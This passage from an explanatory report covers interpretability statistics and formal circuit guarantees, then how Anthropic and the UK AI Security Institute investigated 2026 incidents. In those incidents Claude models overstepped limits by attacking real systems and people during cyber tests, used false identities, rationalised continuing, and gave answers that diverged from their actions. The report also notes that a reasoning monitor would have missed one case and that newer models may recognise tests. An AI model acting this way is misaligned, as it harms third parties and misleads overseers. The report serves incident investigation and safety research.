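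p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised versions does as well as the original model, p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some randomisations, such as rotating the residual stream at random or resetting a single block of layers, take no more compute than one forward pass. Circuit tracing on a fully randomised production model would take more, because researchers would have to train new transcoders.

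An easier control is to choose random features in the trained model. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, swaps using random features succeeded far less often than swaps using labelled groups. This supports the Dallas account but doesn't rule out a rival account that uses the same features.

The paper also proposes a general way to score explanations. Let q be an intervention, R(q) the model's response and P(q) the response that the explanation predicts. If D measures the difference between them, the explanation's error is the average over a stated set of interventions:

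error = average of D(R(q), P(q))

Suppose researchers chose 50 interventions on the Dallas prompt in advance, and their account correctly predicted the model's answer for 40 of them. The error, measured as the share of wrong predictions, would be 0.2. If a rival account also got 40 right, the researchers should report both. The paper recommends stating how certain the result is, how it compares with random controls and which alternatives remain.

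The paper argues that many past improvements to interpretability methods, such as random baselines for probes, were statistical remedies, though they weren't called that. This is its response to researchers who would rather improve the methods than add statistics. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses, from the need for added statistics. That exemption can cover an attribution graph but not a claim about why a production model gave a particular answer.

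### What a proof would establish

Even after 50 successful interventions, the next one could fail. A proof would cover every case within a stated range. The accuracy proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* cover only one-layer transformers, and even for these models the researchers could not shorten the part that deals with what the attention heads copy. The proofs also gave them no new insights into the models.

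A guarantee of average accuracy establishes little about one output. If someone proved that a model answers at least 95% of questions about capitals correctly, its Dallas answer could still be wrong. Running the model already shows that it answers "Austin", so that needs no proof. A useful proof would show that the account still holds when something changes.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two guarantees of this type. In one, a circuit's output scores stay close to the model's for every input near a given one. If f is the model, f_C is the circuit with everything else set to a constant, and x is the original input, then:

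‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

To find such a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and considers removing one component at a time. Each time, it joins the reduced network to the original so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that their outputs can never differ by more than δ. If the verifier succeeds, the algorithm leaves the component out.

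The researchers compared this with a standard method that checks only sampled inputs. The table shows how often each circuit's guarantee held throughout the region around the input.

| Images | Guarantee held, sampling | Guarantee held, proof | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
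| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The provable circuits were only slightly larger, with averages of about 7 to 30 components. Tests of language models could miss failures in the same way, since they also check only a sample of the possible interventions.

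The second guarantee is closer to an account of one output. It keeps the input fixed and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a chosen region could produce:

‖f_C(x, r) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every such set of outside activations r

For the Dallas prompt, this would mean that no change of this kind outside the circuit could move the score for "Austin", or for any other token, by more than δ. If "Austin" led the second-highest-scoring token by more than 2δ, the circuit would certainly give the same answer. This would prove that, within the stated range, the rest of the model was not needed for the answer.

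Such a proof would not show that the circuit's labels were right or that it was the only valid circuit. In one of the paper's examples, a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ always outputs x₂. One valid circuit copies x₂. Another combines x₁ with the XOR of x₁ and x₂, which also gives x₂, and it needs both parts to do so. Both circuits provably match the network on every input, but they describe different computations.

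*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness. It proves that the circuit for a concept stays the same when the set of examples used to find it changes within a fixed limit, which would help with the instability that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured. But the proof is about a concept represented by many examples, so it does not directly verify an account of one output.

These methods would be difficult to apply to a production language model. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and the algorithm needs a separate proof for each component it considers removing. Small changes to text are also harder to define than small changes to an image, because most vectors near the one for "Dallas" don't correspond to any word. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests probabilistic guarantees for future work, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*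 suggests guarantees for typical cases instead of the worst case. Either might work on larger models, but a developer could then say only that an account was very likely to hold.

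## How developers explained troubling outputs in 2026

In 2026, developers had to explain real cases in which their models took harmful actions that nobody had requested. One detailed explanation is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. The investigators read what the model had written, asked it questions, re-ran it on edited transcripts, and used two tools that describe activations in words. The assessment does not describe using attribution graphs, and the transcript that worried the company most contains nearly 1,900 actions, far too many to trace as a whole with such a graph.

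### Tools that describe activations in words

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no examples of correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows what the correct description of an activation would be. One copy of the model writes a paragraph describing an activation, a second copy rebuilds the activation from that paragraph, and the reward depends only on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

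However, this reward doesn't directly measure whether the paragraph is true. Suppose a model is reading about an invoice due on 3 May, and the NLA describes "an unpaid bill due in June". If the second copy can still rebuild nearly the same activation, training does little to correct the month. A reader of the paragraph can't tell which details came from the activation and which the NLA confabulated, or made up.

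Generating several descriptions of the same response helps somewhat. In one analysis, Anthropic's investigators generated five NLA descriptions of each response and counted a signal only if it was clearly present in at least three. This removes inventions that appear once, but not mistakes the NLA makes consistently.

The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. For a chosen word w, researchers find many places in a collection of texts where w comes next, and average the model's activations just before it. If the activations at n such places are h_1 to h_n, the template for the word is:

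t_w = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

The score for w measures how strongly a new activation resembles t_w. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state similar to the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if it writes something else. The T-lens can't produce a made-up story, but single words are ambiguous. A high score for "real" doesn't show what the model represents as real, or whether it represents the word in order to deny it.

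Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that an activation encoded a concept. Showing that the concept affected what the model did would require an intervention, as with any decoding method.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the J-lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate estimate to each group, and learning how much weight to give each group. In practice, the weights mostly filter out groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

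### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

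In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this July explanation as too strong, because it had rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". The explanation was plausible, but nobody had yet tested it. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis.

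The September account cites two forms of misalignment as causes: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. The investigators used four methods to reach this conclusion.

| Method | What the investigators did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Read what the model wrote before each action | Models don't write down everything that affects their actions |
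| Follow-up questions | Stopped the transcript at some point and asked the model about its situation | The answers change with the wording of the question |
| Resampling | Edited the transcript, re-ran the model and counted how often it took the same action | Edits and simulated results don't perfectly match the original test |
| Interpretability tools | Applied the NLA and the T-lens to the model's activations | NLAs confabulate, and the T-lens only scores single words |

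The investigators trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but written reasoning also led to the mistake in July. Experience may help investigators spot its usual faults, but it doesn't make a model's statements about itself accurate. The September assessment is more convincing mainly because it compared those statements with what the model did when the evidence changed.

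Other language models classified most of the written reasoning and answers, and people could not check every classification. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. If a classifier counts too many answers as admissions of harm, it will probably do so in both conditions, so the difference between them may still be informative.

### What Claude Mythos 5 wrote and answered

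The assessment is most critical of Claude Mythos 5. To test whether this model could recognise signs of the real internet, the investigators showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

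This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise much of the evidence and that something in its context changed how it interpreted that evidence. But bias may not explain the whole gap. The separate copies answered a direct question, while the original model commented only when it raised the subject itself. The original model had also read instructions that wrongly said it had no internet access, which would make a simulation seem more likely even to a careful reader.

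The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, although the model had received more evidence that the internet was real. The figure dropped almost to zero after the first compaction, which replaces the earlier transcript with a summary to save space, and rose to about 40% after the second. The answers depended on what was in the context as well as on the facts.

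Answers acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators presented the question as a private note that operators would not read (27%, compared with 13% otherwise). The rate was slightly lower just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% compared with 17%), but this difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the investigators asked why it would go ahead at that probability, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. It had received no new evidence between the two answers, so they can't both be honest reports of the same belief.

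### Changing the evidence and re-running the model

Resampling tests explanations by their consequences for behaviour. The simplest measure is the difference that an edit makes to how often the model takes an action:

effect = share of runs with the action after the edit − share without the edit

If Mythos 5 acted because it thought its targets were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it act less often.

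The investigators tried this at action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding results to contain signs of either a real or a simulated system, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The edits had no significant effect on the share of runs in which it took actions outside the test environment. That share stayed at about 45% at action 67 and between roughly 74% and 89% at action 58.

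This is strong evidence against the July account, which predicted that the two would change together. The model's behavior may still have depended on whether its targets were real. When the investigators added one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never pursued its plan by the original route, but in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

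Two explanations fit these results. Mythos 5 may have needed to be nearly certain that a target was real before this affected its choices, or it may have responded to a plain statement as it would to an instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them, because a line that removes all doubt about a target also sounds like a warning.

In another experiment, the investigators tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. They inserted a message reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

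| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder had the same wording each time, so the model's own intervening work must have weakened its effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reasoning. The result suggests that an instruction given once to such an agent may lose much of its force within a few steps.

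Every run in these resampling experiments begins from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier decisions, so some of the harmful behaviour may simply follow from those decisions. The investigators would have had to re-run the whole test to rule this out. They did build separate simulated versions of the test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. These results confirm that the behaviour was not specific to one transcript, but they don't further explain it.

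Resampling also changes the text a model reads, not its internal activations. Like input attribution, it can show which parts of the context, such as a reminder, influenced an action, but not how the network processed them internally.

### What the interpretability tools added

The NLA and the T-lens addressed whether the model's statements matched its internal state, the question that had led to the July mistake. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own but thinks they weakly suggest that the statements did not fully reflect that state.

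The investigators used the T-lens to examine sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions in these sentences, although no such words appeared in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is only weak evidence of hidden uncertainty, because words of doubt score highly fairly often in other sentences too.

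The NLA gave more specific results. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated while preparing 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the nearby text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned the simulation. Without this restriction, the NLA might just have repeated what the model had written. In one case, the model's reasoning described a payment page as simulated, but the NLA described it as real.

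Still, 19% is hard to interpret without a base rate. An activation that represents a familiar website may produce an NLA description containing "real" because training text describes the site as real, regardless of how the model represents its current situation. Researchers could test this by collecting NLA descriptions from simulated environments and counting how often "real" appears.

The investigators also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. They found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%). Some NLA descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue. If so, the NLA revealed nothing that a reader could not see in the answer itself.

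None of these findings comes from changing an activation and observing the result, so they rate only as plausible on the four-part scale, even though they come from inside the model. A developer could go further by suppressing whatever direction in the activations represents "this is real" and checking whether the model's actions or statements change. If neither changed, the apparent doubt probably played no part in the decision.

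### Different explanations for similar incidents

Resampling gave different explanations for the other incidents, although they looked similar from outside. The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, spent roughly 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided that it was in a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in its own reasoning. When the investigators replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

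This model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the investigators re-ran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, which complicates the obvious explanation that it stopped because it realised the company was real. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name and other details with fictional ones, and rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

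The explanation is correct but incomplete. The model backed off only when the evidence pointed to a real company, but the explanation leaves out the role of chance, since the model did not back off in most runs with exactly the same evidence. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 68% chance of stopping within 20 stretches (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to what would happen. Anyone explaining a single sampled output faces this problem, because a language model may do different things from the same starting point.

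The research model was also more open about its mistakes than Mythos 5. When the investigators asked whether its reading of the evidence had been biased, it at least partly conceded this every time. NLA descriptions suggested rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not proceed against a real target but continued anyway. For comparison, the investigators checked answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. This comparison makes the NLA evidence somewhat better than it was for Mythos 5, but ten answers are still very few.

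Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. The investigators predicted that more evidence that the company was real would make no difference. They tested this, along with the effect of evidence about whether the company had agreed.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the real system |
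|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This explanation has the clearest behavioural support of any in the assessment, because it predicted both which edit would work and which would fail. Most of the activity that remained after the notice appeared was also limited to reading. However, the last two rows don't prove that the model originally acted because it assumed it had permission, since a prohibition might stop it with or without that assumption. The model's answers help address this doubt. In 75% of cases, it said it had authorisation, but it always conceded that it did not when the investigators asked who had granted it.

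### The search for a cause in training

Even a complete account of how a model produced an output would not explain why training made it reason that way. Anthropic searched its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause.

The investigators found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. But it did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour lowered the rate of biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic thinks this may partly explain why newer models do better. This kind of experiment can show that a remedy works without showing what caused the problem.

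Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its biased reasoning repeatedly made claims about a simulation. Those claims led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion as the July account, that nothing real was at risk.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents. METR's access includes transcripts and staff. With closed models, the company being investigated usually controls the evidence behind any explanation, and this arrangement partly addresses that problem.

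### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident allows a comparison between a developer's explanation and an outside one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The worst case again involved Mythos 5. This time the internet access was deliberate, and AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

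In its first statement, AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been about what the model believed. AISI researchers said in August that they were not yet sure how far the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two organisations then shared transcripts and findings, and published separate assessments on 23 October.

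*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AISI took the summary that had replaced the model's earlier transcript and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the model's target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

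With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This closely matches Anthropic's results from a different test. In both tests, facts about the target changed what the model said but not what it did, while explicit statements or instructions usually stopped it.

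Most of the other models Järviniemi and colleagues tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended partly on how the question was worded. When they asked only whether the person was real, instead of whether the action would cause harm, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the written reasoning can't be used to explain how the model weighed harm.

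They describe Mythos 5's behaviour as "motivated reasoning" for two reasons. First, they listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. Second, all the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would let the model continue. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

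The second argument depends on the researchers' ability to spot bad reasoning on both sides. They knew the person was real, so they may have been less likely to notice a weak argument for the correct answer. The experiments in which the model's actions didn't follow its answers avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge the model's arguments.

Anthropic's account of the same incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In July, Anthropic had described similar behaviour as closer to an operational failure.

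XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of being tested. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often.

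Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests. Anthropic's training experiments support the first explanation, but models might also recognise the biased-reasoning test it used. Tools that read activations might help, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, but AISI's experiments used only written reasoning, answers and actions. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them, though they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning.

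AISI also had little information about how the models were trained, so it had only indirect evidence for its view that training had favoured task completion too strongly. Anthropic had that information for its own incidents and still found no single cause. Better access would help outside investigators, but on this evidence it would not be enough to identify a single cause.

### What the laboratories now aim for

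Investigations like these need answers within weeks, but much circuits research began as an attempt to understand whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, chooses those that best suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment.

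One reason was that complicated methods had not always been worth the extra effort. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk given at the same time, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model knew that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, had worked better there than more complex methods. He argued that researchers should test their tools on measurable tasks clearly connected to a safety goal, instead of pursuing complete understanding.

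This approach works well for explaining incidents because an investigator needs only enough evidence to choose between a few specific explanations, such as whether Opus 4.7 misjudged what was real or what it was allowed to do. Editing one line of a transcript can be enough to settle the question. A risk is that an investigator who tests only two explanations will miss a third and accept an answer that is too simple.

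Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

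One reason Lindsey gives is that the incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

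The order of trust in the September assessment seems temporary. Investigators trusted written reasoning most and interpretability among the least, but future models may write down less of what matters. If that happens before tools such as NLAs become more reliable, later incidents could be harder to explain than those of 2026. Resampling would still work because it measures actions, but investigators would need a good idea of what to edit.

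Others think the field should continue to aim for full decomposition, an account of a network in terms of all its parts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Without understanding a model's internal mechanisms, developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Investigating incidents after they happen doesn't give them that ability, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

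*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious research might one day provide a guarantee that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, but that it is less clear what comparable gain the pragmatic approach offers beyond strengthening existing strategies. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream measure. It accepts that pure research is slow, that nobody can specify its benefits in advance, and that this makes it hard to defend when people expect powerful AI soon.

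Anthropic wrongly answered the question of whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements about a simulation in July, and could not settle it in September. A guarantee of honest reporting would have answered it. The neuron research of late 2026 gives some support to the ambitious view, because it suggests that the basic parts of a model may be easier to read than most researchers had thought. But readable neurons are still far from a guarantee about beliefs, because someone would first have to work out which combination of them, across thousands of tokens, amounts to believing that a target is real.
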